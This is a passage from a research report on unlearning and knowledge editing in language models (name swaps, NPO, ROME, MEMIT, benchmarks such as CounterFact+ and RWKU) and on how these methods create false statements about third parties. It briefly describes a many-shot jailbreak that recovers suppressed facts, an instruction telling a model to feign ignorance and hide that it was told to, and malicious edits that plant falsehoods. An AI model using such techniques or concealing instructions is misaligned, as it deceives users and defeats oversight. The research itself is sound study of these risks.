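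Instructing the model not to discuss the targets made it abstain even more often, but it also declined to name Donald Trump's television programme, which had nothing to do with the removal. The facts were still in the model. Liu and colleagues tried a jailbreak that puts up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people before the real question. The jailbreak lowered the instruction's forgetting score from 83 to 5 out of 100, while the averaged name swap's score stayed at about 86.

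### A poet, a pope and an actress

Benedetto Varchi was an Italian humanist, historian and poet. When asked about Varchi's professions, the model altered by NPO began its answer by saying that Benedict XVI, the former pope, had a distinguished academic career. "Benedetto" is the Italian form of "Benedict", so the training may have pushed the model from one man to a far more famous one with a similar name. Benedict did have an academic career, so the statement is true of him, but it is the wrong answer to a question about Varchi. In an answer about a crime, the same mistake would amount to accusing Benedict.

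Most of the other altered models kept Varchi's name and invented a life for him. With the Harry Potter method, he became a Swiss-Italian mathematician who lived from 1684 to 1743, and with the improved swap using one name, he became a Swiss-Italian physician. Even the model trained on abstaining answers described him as a seventeenth-century physician and alchemist. Only the averaged method and the plain instruction made the model abstain.

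Unlearning also changed the models' answers about a neighbouring fact. Varchi's page links to the Tuscan town of Montevarchi, and one test question is about the town's industries under the Medici. The model altered by NPO answered about Montepulciano, a different Tuscan town. Another model, trained to give lower scores to the original words of the target's page, merged the two towns, describing Montepulciano as "now known as Montevarchio". If an altered model can merge two towns with similar names, it could presumably do the same with two people.

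The clearest case of a substitute appearing in an answer comes from a trial without the swap back. Liu's team chose famous substitutes to make the effect easy to see, and replaced the actress Dany Robin with Donald Trump. When a user asked for Robin's birth name, the model answered that Trump's birth name is Donald John Trump. Again, the answer is true but about the wrong person. With the swap back, the same training would instead push the model towards giving Trump's details as Robin's. This would keep Trump's name out of the answer, but the error would be harder to notice because nothing would point to another person.

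### The twenty invented names

Liu and colleagues found that little-known substitutes worked better than famous ones, so they had GPT-4 generate random names. The list includes Ann Drummond, Jorge Delgado, Amy Blackwood, Heinrich Pfeiffer and Paul Marston. They don't mention checking whether real people have these names, and some probably do because the combinations are so ordinary.

Using invented names departs from the theory in a way that helps third parties. The formula assumes facts about real people, but the model has none about an invented Amy Blackwood and can only base its answers on the sound of the name and the surrounding text. The exception is an invented name that also belongs to someone in the training data. If a real Heinrich Pfeiffer appeared there, the model would use what it learned about him to complete a passage about the invented one, and swapping the target's name back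 in would attach that information to the target. Each name has a weight of only one in 20, so a single match should rarely decide an answer. But the team used the same 20 names for all 100 targets, so the model's answers about one namesake could affect its answers about all 100 targets.

This method is safer for the namesake's reputation than simple replacement. Because it swaps the names back, it never trains the model to attribute the target's actions to Heinrich Pfeiffer.

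### Full marks for a false answer

A removal can count as successful even when the model's new output is false, as an early example shows. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used gradient ascent to make small language models forget passages they had memorised. One passage came from the "About me" page of a real American blogger. Given the first 100 tokens, the original model recited the rest word for word. The altered model broke off during a list of media outlets that had mentioned the blogger and continued with "The British singer", who was supposedly in the news for recent singles. One of these singles is "What Makes You Beautiful", a real One Direction song, so the profile now credits the blogger with other people's work.

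Jang's team treated a passage as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. They used two measures. One counts the runs of ten tokens that the model's continuation shares with the original, and the other counts how often the model predicts the next token correctly. Neither depends on whether the new text is true, so a paragraph about a singer who does not match the blogger at all scores as well as a refusal.

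Liu and colleagues count invention as a failure under one of their five criteria, but two of the others don't penalize it. For privacy, GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 3 and was told to give a 3 both to "I don't know" and to false information about the target. For quality, it was told to ignore accuracy and treat fabrications about the target as appropriate. The team shortened full names to surnames before the quality rating because GPT-4 kept marking down fluent answers for being untrue. The invented Swiss-Italian physician can therefore earn full marks for privacy and quality, and lose points only on abstention.

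It makes sense to measure privacy and truth separately, because a false biography does hide the real one. But it is dangerous for a developer to report only the privacy score. NPO, the method that confused a poet with a pope, scored 0.93 on privacy, tied for the highest in the table. The questions about linked entities can reveal a lost fact, but none of the five criteria directly penalises an answer about the target for saying something false about somebody else.

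Researchers still disagree about whether a false answer counts as success. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) describes a model that should forget the title of a fictitious author's book. The altered model gives another title, and the paper treats this as the desired behaviour because the new title no longer resembles the old one. This harms nobody when the author is fictitious, but the same answer about a real author could credit them with someone else's book. By contrast, *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) classifies an invented substitute as dishonest and considers it more misleading for users than an admission of uncertainty.

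Part of the disagreement comes from treating a retrained model as the ideal. In a separate test with fictional authors, Liu's team found that using one substitute name matched a retrained model better than using 20, because the retrained model also gave sharply peaked predictions. A developer who wants to match retraining may therefore have to accept more confidently invented answers than one who wants the model to abstain.

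### A rerun with newer models

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, repeated the test on ten of the people with Llama 3.1 8B. After their version of the name swap, the model abstained on only 9% of the questions, and another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, abstained on 12%, far below the 82% that Liu and colleagues measured with one name. The training text is a more likely cause of this gap than the newer model alone, because Liu's team reported similar trends for Llama 3 and Llama 2. Sun's team had the original model write passages about unrelated people and then put the target's name into them, while Liu's team used the target's own page. The result of a name swap therefore seems to depend heavily on details of the procedure.

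Some of the answers would mislead anyone who relied on them. The altered model called Wattenbach "Chancellor of Germany", an office he never held. It also placed Rantzau in the state of New York, apparently because one of the training passages named the United States instead of Germany. Liu's team had used Rantzau as their example of a fact that unlearning should leave unchanged.

Sun and colleagues also asked the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether Wattenbach was born in Geneva. The altered model answered "yes" to all 522 questions about the targets for which the right answer was "no". The original model was also unreliable, answering 70% of one group of these questions correctly and 52% of the other. Sun's team also varied the strength of the training and found that the better a model hid the target's real facts, the more often it answered "yes" (correlation 0.84).

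This may be the most worrying result for third parties, although the questions did not involve accusations. Suppose a developer removes A in this way and a user then asks whether A's accountant, B, helped with the fraud. If the tendency extends to accusations, the model will say "yes" because the question contains A's name. Neither team tested such questions. They would be easy to add, since a developer needs only a list of people connected with the target and a few false claims about each.

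### Training models to abstain

The direct way to avoid a false substitute is to train the model to decline questions about the forgotten person. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes refinements that also train the model to keep giving its normal answers to all other questions, so that it does not start refusing at random. Liu's team tried one such scheme on their 100 people. The model forgot them well and invented little, but it also refused many ordinary questions.

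Sun and colleagues instead generated 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each target and trained the model to give every option the same probability. With five options, each should get 0.20, whether or not it is correct. They also trained the model to keep its original predictions on questions about 100 celebrities, which stopped it from giving equal probabilities for everyone. The developer does not need to know the right answers or invent a false biography.

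The altered model then abstained on 93% of open questions about the targets, compared with 9% for the name swap. With Qwen, it abstained on 88%. These rates were high partly because Sun's team adjusted the strength of the training until the model declined to write about the target. When they forced it to answer "yes" or "no", it still said "yes" to more than half of the false claims.

On open questions about linked entities, the abstaining model scored 61, slightly above the original's 60, while the name swap lowered the score to 56. On multiple-choice questions, the abstaining model got 63% correct, compared with 77% for the original and 73% for the name swap. Sun's team attributes the drop to training only on multiple-choice questions.

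A model that refuses a question once may not refuse it again. Gu and colleagues tested nine unlearning methods on questions about dangerous biology and counted how often each model refused again when they repeated a question. One model had first undergone RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget set, and had then trained on "I don't know" answers. It refused 63% of the questions at first, but only 26% both times. Gu and colleagues' own method steers the model's internal state towards the one it has when it refuses. With this method, the model refused 61% of the questions at first and 45% both times. When they combined it with a different unlearning method, the figures were 64% and 63%.

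They also found that some models only appeared to abstain. When they added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, models altered by gradient ascent or NPO picked it very often. But these models also picked the fifth option very often when it was an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California. With the options in random order, NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18%, about what guessing would give.

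None of Gu's questions concern people, so the percentages may not carry over to biographies. The pattern still matters because many users repeat a question when a chatbot refuses to answer. If a model says it does not know who committed a fraud but names somebody on the second attempt, its first answer has not prevented the accusation. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) notes that only a few researchers have used unlearning to reduce false statements, and that most of them work on models that process images as well as text.

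An instruction can instead be too broad. *Cortex* (2026) includes one that tells a model to claim to know nothing about ten real people, including Stephen King, Warren Buffett and Prince Harry, and to hide that it was told to do so. The instruction also covers their works, their life events and "anything directly related to them", so a model that follows it literally might deny knowing about Prince Harry's relatives, even though they are not on the list.

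## Changing single facts and the effect on other facts

Knowledge editing is supposed to change one answer and leave the rest of the model alone. A developer might use it when a model misstates the verdict in someone's trial. Every edit replaces the old answer with a new one, and the danger for third parties is that the model also uses the new answer in statements about them. All the evidence in this section comes from models that researchers edited, most of them small by current standards.

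### How an edit works

An edit changes the object in a triple of subject, relation and object, so $(s, r, o)$ becomes $(s, r, o^*)$. For example, (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French) becomes (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, English). Darrieux was a French actress, so the new triple is false, as it is in most research edits. Researchers prefer false facts because the model cannot have learned them beforehand.

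Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, investigated where a model stores a fact by running the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 XL three times on each of 1,000 statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the normal run. When that state was in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, this recovered 8.7 of the lost points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward module, which processes each token separately.

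Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one matrix of weights $W$ in such a module as a lookup table. The input is a list of numbers $k$, called the key, which represents the subject. The output $Wk$, called the value, carries what the model has learned about that subject. ROME replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

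where

- $k_*$ is the key of the edited subject, averaged over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name;
- $v_*$ is the new value, which a search procedure chooses so that the model gives the new answer while its predictions after "[name] is a" stay close to the old ones;
- $Wk_*$ is the old value, so $v_* - Wk_*$ is the shift that the edit is meant to produce;
- $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ reduces the influence of directions that many keys share;
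- $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that a row times a column gives a single number.

Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the lookup for the edited subject now returns the new value. ROME uses the matrix that does this with the smallest total squared error on the sampled keys, but a small total can still include a large error for one person.

The key contains the subject's name but not the question about the subject, because the question usually comes later in the sentence. An edit to A's mother tongue therefore changes the value that the model also uses for A's profession and family. Only the search for $v_*$ preserves those other facts.

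ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If a developer edits how the model completes "A was convicted of", the model's answer to "Who was convicted of the fraud?" may not change.

### How much of the edit reaches somebody else

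The formula also gives the effect on any other person. Let $k$ be that person's key and multiply it by the new matrix:

$$W'k = Wk + \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The other person's value moves in the same direction as the edited subject's, by the fraction in front of the bracket. The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for someone whose key is orthogonal to $k_*$ after the correction by $C^{-1}$. For people whom the model represents similarly to the subject, the fraction is in between, so the edit partly changes their values too.

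Suppose a model wrongly outputs that a court acquitted A of fraud, and a developer corrects the verdict to "convicted". A's business partner, B, was also tried, and was acquitted. The edit raises the score of "convicted" relative to "acquitted" by 10 for A, and 0.3 of that change carries over to B, which is a rise of 3. If "acquitted" had led by 2 for B, "convicted" now leads by 1. Counting only these two answers, the probability that the model outputs "convicted" for B goes from 12% to 73%. If "acquitted" had led by 6, the probability would rise only from 0.2% to about 5%. A true correction can therefore produce a false accusation against a third party, most likely when the model's scores for the two answers were already close.

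The 0.3 is exact for the output of the edited matrix. The example assumes that later layers, which also affect the answer, pass the shift on in proportion, but they may not.

An edit to a fact about A can apply almost in full to another real person with exactly the same name. The key comes from the name and the words before it, so unless those words distinguish the two people, their keys are nearly the same and the fraction in the formula is close to 1. Meng's team did not test this.

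With many edits the shifts add up. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the total for a fact $j$ after $n$ edits:

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, k_j)\,\delta_i$$

where $p$ is the fraction above and $\delta_i$ is the shift that edit $i$ makes for its own subject. The total is sure to be zero only if every $p$ is zero, which would require the model to store its facts in directions at right angles to each other once the keys have been rescaled by $C^{-1/2}$. A model has far more facts than directions, so it cannot do this. Hu's team found overlaps in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most pairs of facts had a $p$ close to zero and a few had a large one, while larger models had less overlap overall. For third parties, this means that an average can look reassuring while a handful of people absorb most of the damage.

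The damage can also grow abruptly. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured it by perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text lower probability. After a single ROME edit, perplexity on other facts changed by about 6 at most. After 50 edits on different subjects, it changed by more than 600, even for facts with no recorded connection to the edited ones. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads each change over several layers, kept the change to about 4 even after 200 edits. The steep growth is therefore partly due to ROME, though a developer who handles requests one at a time may well accumulate hundreds of edits.

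### Facts that should change and facts that should not

Papers on editing use "ripple effect" for opposite things. Wang's team uses it for damage that editing methods should eliminate completely, and reports that 16.51% of unrelated facts suffered severely under the best existing method. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use it for the changes that logically follow from an edit, and an editor fails if those changes do not happen. This report follows the second usage and calls the unwanted kind "spillover". A score showing "fewer ripple effects" may therefore mean that a method is safer for third parties or that it leaves the model contradicting itself.

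Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark called RippleEdits from Wikidata. They give its size as 5,000 edits, although the three groups they describe add up to 4,000: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects. Six kinds of test question accompany the edits. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a false brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column shows ROME's accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups:

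| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Carminowe's sibling? | Yes | 26.5 |
| Compositionality I | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | Yes | 37.9 |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes | 37.7 |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Yes | at least 86.8 |
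| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sister? | No | – |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No | 37.6 |

The benchmark counted only successful edits and questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, so accuracy on facts such as who Prince's mother is would have been 100% without the edit. After ROME edits, the model got more than 60% of these questions wrong, which fits with the key containing the name but not the question. Two other methods did about as badly on relation specificity. MEMIT scored 39.1%, and MEND, which trains a helper network to turn an ordinary training step into a small edit, scored 34.4%.

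Across four models with up to 20 billion weights, the methods averaged between 38% and 66% over all six tests. Larger models did better. The logical consequences of an edit were much harder to get right for popular subjects. On GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, ROME got 53.8% of these consequences right for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen's team suggests that this is because a famous person has more connected facts to update.

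Cohen's team got the best scores without changing the model's weights. They put the new fact at the start of the question, after the words "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 points on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and by more than 10 on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. On GPT-3, whose weights they could not edit, this method averaged between 78% and 90%, depending on the group of facts.

Putting the fact in the prompt also led to safer failures than editing the model with ROME. Among 200 wrong answers from LLaMA, the model abstained in 71% of those given with the fact in the prompt and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 18%. After ROME edits, the figures were 45% and 34.5%. However, the developer has to supply the fact every time it is relevant, and anyone who runs the model without that prompt gets the old answer.

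### A corrected fact and an uncorrected relative

If an edit to one fact doesn't carry over to related facts, a false claim about who someone is related to can stay in the model after everyone believes it is gone. Suppose a model wrongly says that D, a teacher, is the daughter of A, who committed fraud. D complains, and the developer changes her father in the model from A to E, her real father. Someone who asks the model who D's father is now gets the right answer. But the edit should also remove D from the list of A's children, stop the model from calling A's son her brother, and make her a sister of E's other children.

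If none of this happens, the model names different fathers for D depending on how the user asks. A journalist researching A's family still reads that D is the fraudster's daughter. The developer will probably not notice, because the obvious check is to ask the model who D's father is, and that question returns the edited answer.

Ripples, the changes an edit causes in related facts, help only if the edit is true. Suppose D's father is A, but the developer edits the model to name E instead, to hide the connection. An editor that handled ripples perfectly would make the model consistently but falsely say that D is the sister of E's children and the stepdaughter of E's wife. A less thorough editor would leave contradictions that might at least make a user suspicious. Editors that do better on ripple tests therefore make false substitutes more harmful, even as they make true corrections more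 complete.

### Why naming the edited person brings out the damage

Meng's team created CounterFact, a benchmark of 21,919 false facts, to measure spillover. For each edit, it tests the model on other subjects that share the original answer. After an edit changes Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, for example, it checks other French speakers, such as the philosopher Montesquieu, and counts a success if the model still rates "French" as more probable than "English". ROME looked nearly harmless by this measure. The specificity score was 78.1% for the unedited GPT-2 XL, 75.4% after ROME edits, 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.9% after MEND.

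Sample texts in the same paper give examples of spillover. One edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the MEND edit, the model also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine and studying the immune system. The ROME edit did not change Millikan's field, which Meng and colleagues count as a success. But the unedited model had written that Curie often collaborated with his wife, Marie, on radiation research, and the ROME-edited model replaced her with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. Lister was a real surgeon who had no such partnership with Curie. The MEND-edited model credited Curie and Henri Becquerel with discovering the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered.

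CounterFact can catch an error like the one about Millikan, who shares Curie's old field. It would miss the false claims about Lister and Becquerel and the disappearance of Marie Curie, because these occurred in sentences about Pierre Curie, and the specificity test uses only prompts about the neighbours themselves. It also compares only two answers, so a model that called Montesquieu a native Spanish speaker would pass as long as "French" remained more likely than "English". One sample per method is too few to show how common such errors are.

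Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, changed the test in a simple way. Their version, CounterFact+, puts the edit in front of each question: "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The specificity scores, as shares of correct answers, were:

| | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact+ | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-J, CounterFact+ |
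|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

GPT-J lost 20 points even without an edit, probably because models tend to repeat a word that has just appeared in their input. It lost 46 points after editing with ROME, so the edit accounts for the other 26.

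The formula suggests why naming Darrieux in the prompt can change what the model says about Montesquieu. When the prompt mentions only Montesquieu, his key picks up a small fraction of the shift. Once the prompt names Darrieux, her key appears at the end of her name and the edited matrix produces the whole shift. Later layers copy information from earlier tokens to the place where the model writes its answer, so they can carry the shift into the sentence about Montesquieu. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call edited facts that spill over in this way "loud". In their opening example, a smaller model edited to place the Louvre in Rome also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt mentioned the Louvre.

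They also compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the edit, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference. With the edit in the prompt, the difference was about five times as large as without it for ROME on GPT-J, and about eleven times as large for MEMIT. Part of the difference came from words that were only related to the new answer, such as "Vatican" after an edit about Rome.

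CounterFact+ is closer to ordinary use than it may look. People who ask about a fraud case name several of the people involved in the same message, and a biography of B will mention A. An edit about A is most likely to affect a statement about B when the two are mentioned together like this. A developer who tests each neighbour in a separate question will miss this effect.

The unedited models' scores show that putting new facts in the prompt can also worsen a model's answers about other people. A single false sentence about Darrieux had this effect on GPT-J without any change to its weights. Cohen's tests would barely detect this, because they concentrate on facts connected with the edited subject.

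### Whether some groups suffer more

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the damage depends on race, geographic origin or sex in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*. Their dataset, Seesaw-CF, contains 3,516 edits to the gender, field of work, citizenship, birthplace or native language of real people. After each edit, they tested the model on other people for whom the new answer was already correct. For instance, changing a Dutch mathematician's native language to English should not make the model less confident that Barack Obama's native language is English.

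Researchers applied MEMIT to five models and counted the combinations of group and property for which average confidence in the correct answer fell. The 7-billion-weight Mistral-instruct did worst. Its confidence fell in 33% of the combinations for race, 25.7% for geographic origin and 37.5% for gender. The figure for gender is the highest, but it represents only three of eight combinations.

The most affected racial groups were Black, East Asian and Jewish people, and the most affected regions were the Middle East, East Asia and Western Europe. The results are too inconsistent to say that editing always harms minorities most. Fine-tuning GPT-J mainly reduced its confidence about people from North America and Europe. After edits with MEMIT, Llama 2 and both Mistral models lost more confidence about men than about women. MEND's edits to citizenship showed a clearer bias. They reduced confidence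 in the citizenship of Black people from African countries and East Asian people from Asian countries, but had less effect on confidence in the citizenship of people from North American countries. Lower confidence does not necessarily change a model's answer, and Halevy and colleagues did not count false statements about individuals in this part of the experiment.

Editing a person's gender also made GPT-J worse at naming their field of work. It named the right field for 24% of the people in the gender test before any edit, 7% after edits with MEMIT and 2% after edits with MEND. Three annotators compared 252 pairs of texts from before and after MEMIT edits. They found significantly more sexism after edits to gender, and more xenophobia, racism and classism after edits to citizenship. One text began by describing the physicist Arthur Leonard Schawlow as "a female cat".

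Most gender edits went from male to female, and most citizenship edits went from a European country to one in Asia, the Middle East or Africa. The annotators may therefore have seen prejudices that the model already had about women and foreigners, and that the edits applied to new people. Edits in the opposite direction would help to separate the explanations. A transgender person who asks a company to correct a model would get a bad result whichever explanation is right.

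### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

A developer cannot test every fact in a model after every edit, so it would help to know where to look. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed comparing gradients. The gradient of an answer lists, for every weight in the model, how much a small change would raise or lower that answer's probability. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine of the angle between two gradients:

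$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

Here $q$ and $a$ are the question and answer for facts $x$ and $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. If two facts depend on the same weights in the same way, the value is close to 1.

GradSim had a correlation of up to 0.85 with successful ripples, but Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation on the RippleEdits questions whose answers should stay the same. GradSim can therefore help predict whether a correction will carry over to the model's answers about D's supposed brother, but not whether it will damage the answers about an uninvolved neighbour.

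Their examples also show that an edit can spread crudely. After an edit made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the models answered "Syria" when asked which country he was *not* a citizen of, and also when asked for his language. If accusations behave the same way, a model edited to link a person to a crime could also name that person when asked who was cleared of it.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared facts with CLaRE, a method that needs fewer computing resources. For each fact, CLaRE records the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name, in the last of the layers that matter most for facts. It then takes the cosine between the states for two facts. For the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, CLaRE stores about 16 kilobytes per fact, while GradSim needs 32 gigabytes. The team could therefore compare all pairs among 11,427 facts about 6,140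 subjects.

The researchers checked the predictions on 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, using five editing methods and three models. CLaRE's correlation with the actual change in the model's output was between 0.70 and 0.92, and on average 62.2% higher than GradSim's. These correlations are probably somewhat higher than they would be in a random sample, because the researchers chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes. In a random sample, most effects would be small and harder to rank.

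The map is more useful for third parties than the correlation. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts, and Audrey Hepburn's birthplace with 1,222. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links connected different subjects. If the predictions hold, an edit about Hepburn could disturb statements about hundreds of other people. This would explain results like one in the audit by Pope and colleagues, where an edit about a theatre director's place of death seems to have affected biographies of unrelated entertainers.

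The figure of 1,257 for Winslet is a forecast that Baser and colleagues based on similarity, not on 1,257 measurements. A person can appear on the map only if somebody has put a fact about them into the collection, and private individuals are mostly missing from Wikidata and the benchmarks built on it. A developer would have to add A's relatives, colleagues and co-defendants by hand, but the comparisons would take very little computing time, at about a third of a second each.

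### Editing methods in 2026

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured ripples and spillover separately. Across five editing methods on GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did change, while 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. The second figure was highest, at 71.2%, for AlphaEdit, which restricts each update to directions that leave a stored sample of existing knowledge untouched. Protecting a general sample evidently does little to protect the facts closest to the edit.

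Their own method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization or JNO, first draws up two lists: facts that must change together with the edit, and neighbouring facts that must not. It then chooses the new values $v_i$ for everything on the first list at once, by minimizing

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)\;+\;\alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2\;+\;\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\,\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes each new answer probable. The second keeps each shift small, and is stricter when $d_i$, the key's largest similarity to the key of any protected fact, is high. The third keeps the new values of closely related facts close together, with $s_{ij}$ larger for keys that are nearer each other. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the terms. Finally, JNO rejects the edit if the planned values would not produce the intended answers.

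Huang's team compared the methods on 839 edits about popular subjects, in batches of ten. These are the results for Llama 3 with eight billion weights, in percent:

| Method | States the new fact | Logical consequences correct | Other facts about the subject kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.3 | 53.8 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.2 | 58.3 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.2 | 60.5 | 55.7 |
| SAKE | 99.1 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
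| JNO | 96.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |

The second term provides most of the protection, and without it JNO's score in the last column falls to 56.1. But it protects only the listed facts. An inspection of sample lists found that about 90% were valid and free of conflicts, which is good for facts in Wikidata, though a list of a private person's relations would be harder to compile. Even at the best score, more than a quarter of the tested facts were wrong after editing.

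Even with better planning, protecting one fact limits how far an edit can change another. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a weight update of limited size, the largest shift that leaves a protected fact unchanged is proportional to $\sqrt{1-d_i^2}$. At a similarity $d_i$ of 0.3, this allows 95% of the maximum shift, but at 0.9 it allows 44%, which may be too little for the edit to work. The developer then has to choose between correcting the statement about A and keeping what the model says about B accurate. JNO refused 3.7% of the edits, and a refusal protects B but leaves the old false statement about A in place.

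*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) addresses the fraction in ROME's formula, which gives every subject with some similarity to the target some of the shift. ALOE gives each edit a threshold, so that a partial match such as 0.3 can count as zero. After 839 to 1,301 edits on three models of seven or eight billion weights, ALOE kept 98% to 100% of the unedited model's answers to unrelated prompts. On Llama 3.1, AlphaEdit kept only 33% to 58%, and ROME and MEMIT had largely stopped working.

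The tradeoff is that the edit often fails when someone rewords the question. ALOE gave the new answer to 96% to 99.9% of the original questions but to only 22% to 47% of rephrased ones, compared with 80% to 90% for AlphaEdit on Llama 3.1. A falsely accused person gains little from a correction that removes the accusation for one wording but leaves it for most others. The near-perfect preservation scores also come from ordinary benchmarks, including CounterFact, not from CounterFact+, where the prompt names the edited person next to somebody else.

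Editing also damages other facts in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), these models kept 51% to 73% of the facts about an edited subject that should not have changed, compared with 41% to 65% for left-to-right models. Benchmarks may also overstate how well editing works in use. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites the QAEdit test, in which edits that had succeeded on their original prompts worked less well with natural questions, free-form answers and repeated editing.

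### False relatives in the benchmarks, and false edits on purpose

The standard tests routinely use edits that insert false facts about real people into a model. In RippleEdits, one edit changes Bill Gates's spouse to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, a sixteenth-century Italian noblewoman. Cohen's team created such edits by taking the object of another triple with the same relation, which keeps the false fact plausible in form. Every false spouse is therefore a person whom Wikidata lists as the spouse of somebody else, and some of these people may be alive.

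The method that produced a false marriage to a Renaissance marchioness could also pair two living people. That marriage is too absurd to mislead anyone, and the edited models are test copies, but the team published the dataset. Its sentences state false family ties as facts, and they could end up in the training text of later models if developers do not filter them out. Editing facts about invented people would avoid this, but a model has no existing knowledge about them that an edit could damage.

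People can also use editing to plant falsehoods, as Meng's team warned when they published ROME. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *EditRisk-Bench* that malicious edits reliably made models give false, biased or unsafe answers while largely preserving their general abilities, which makes the edits hard to detect. Good scores on general tests are therefore no evidence that a model from an unknown source is accurate about a particular person.

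## Forgetting famous people and the effect on related knowledge

A developer who removes a person from a model also has to test the model on related facts. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test, built from 200 very famous people, including Stephen King, Taylor Swift and Warren Buffett. All the evidence in this section comes from experiments in which researchers altered models. Some experiments removed people, while others removed dangerous texts or single facts and so provide less direct evidence about harm to third parties.

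### How the test chooses neighbours

Jin's team took a public ranking of famous people and kept the 200 whose Wikipedia pages had the most views. They assume that a developer knows only the target's name and a short description, so the original model writes texts about the target, and these serve as the forget set.

The neighbours come from links on the target's Wikipedia page, as in the name-swap study by Liu and colleagues. Jin's team filtered them by popularity and used GPT-4 to find those closely related to the target but not wholly part of it. After forgetting Stephen King, for example, a model should no longer be able to say who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. The original Llama 3 with eight billion weights could answer all 11,379 of the test's questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences about neighbours.

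Two of these choices probably make unlearning look safer than it is. The popularity filter leaves out most private relatives and colleagues. GPT-4 was also told to keep the target out of the neighbour questions, but Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that edits do far more damage when the prompt names the edited person.

The test includes one kind of question that Liu's lacks, the reverse query, whose answer is the target's own name. An example is "Who is the great-granddaughter of Conrad Hilton?" The question "Who committed the fraud?" has the same form.

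### Forgetting against keeping

The score for each answer is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. Jin's team removed one person at a time and averaged over 100 people. These are their results for Llama 3, in percent:

| Method | Facts about the target (lower is better) | Facts about neighbours | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
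| Original model | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
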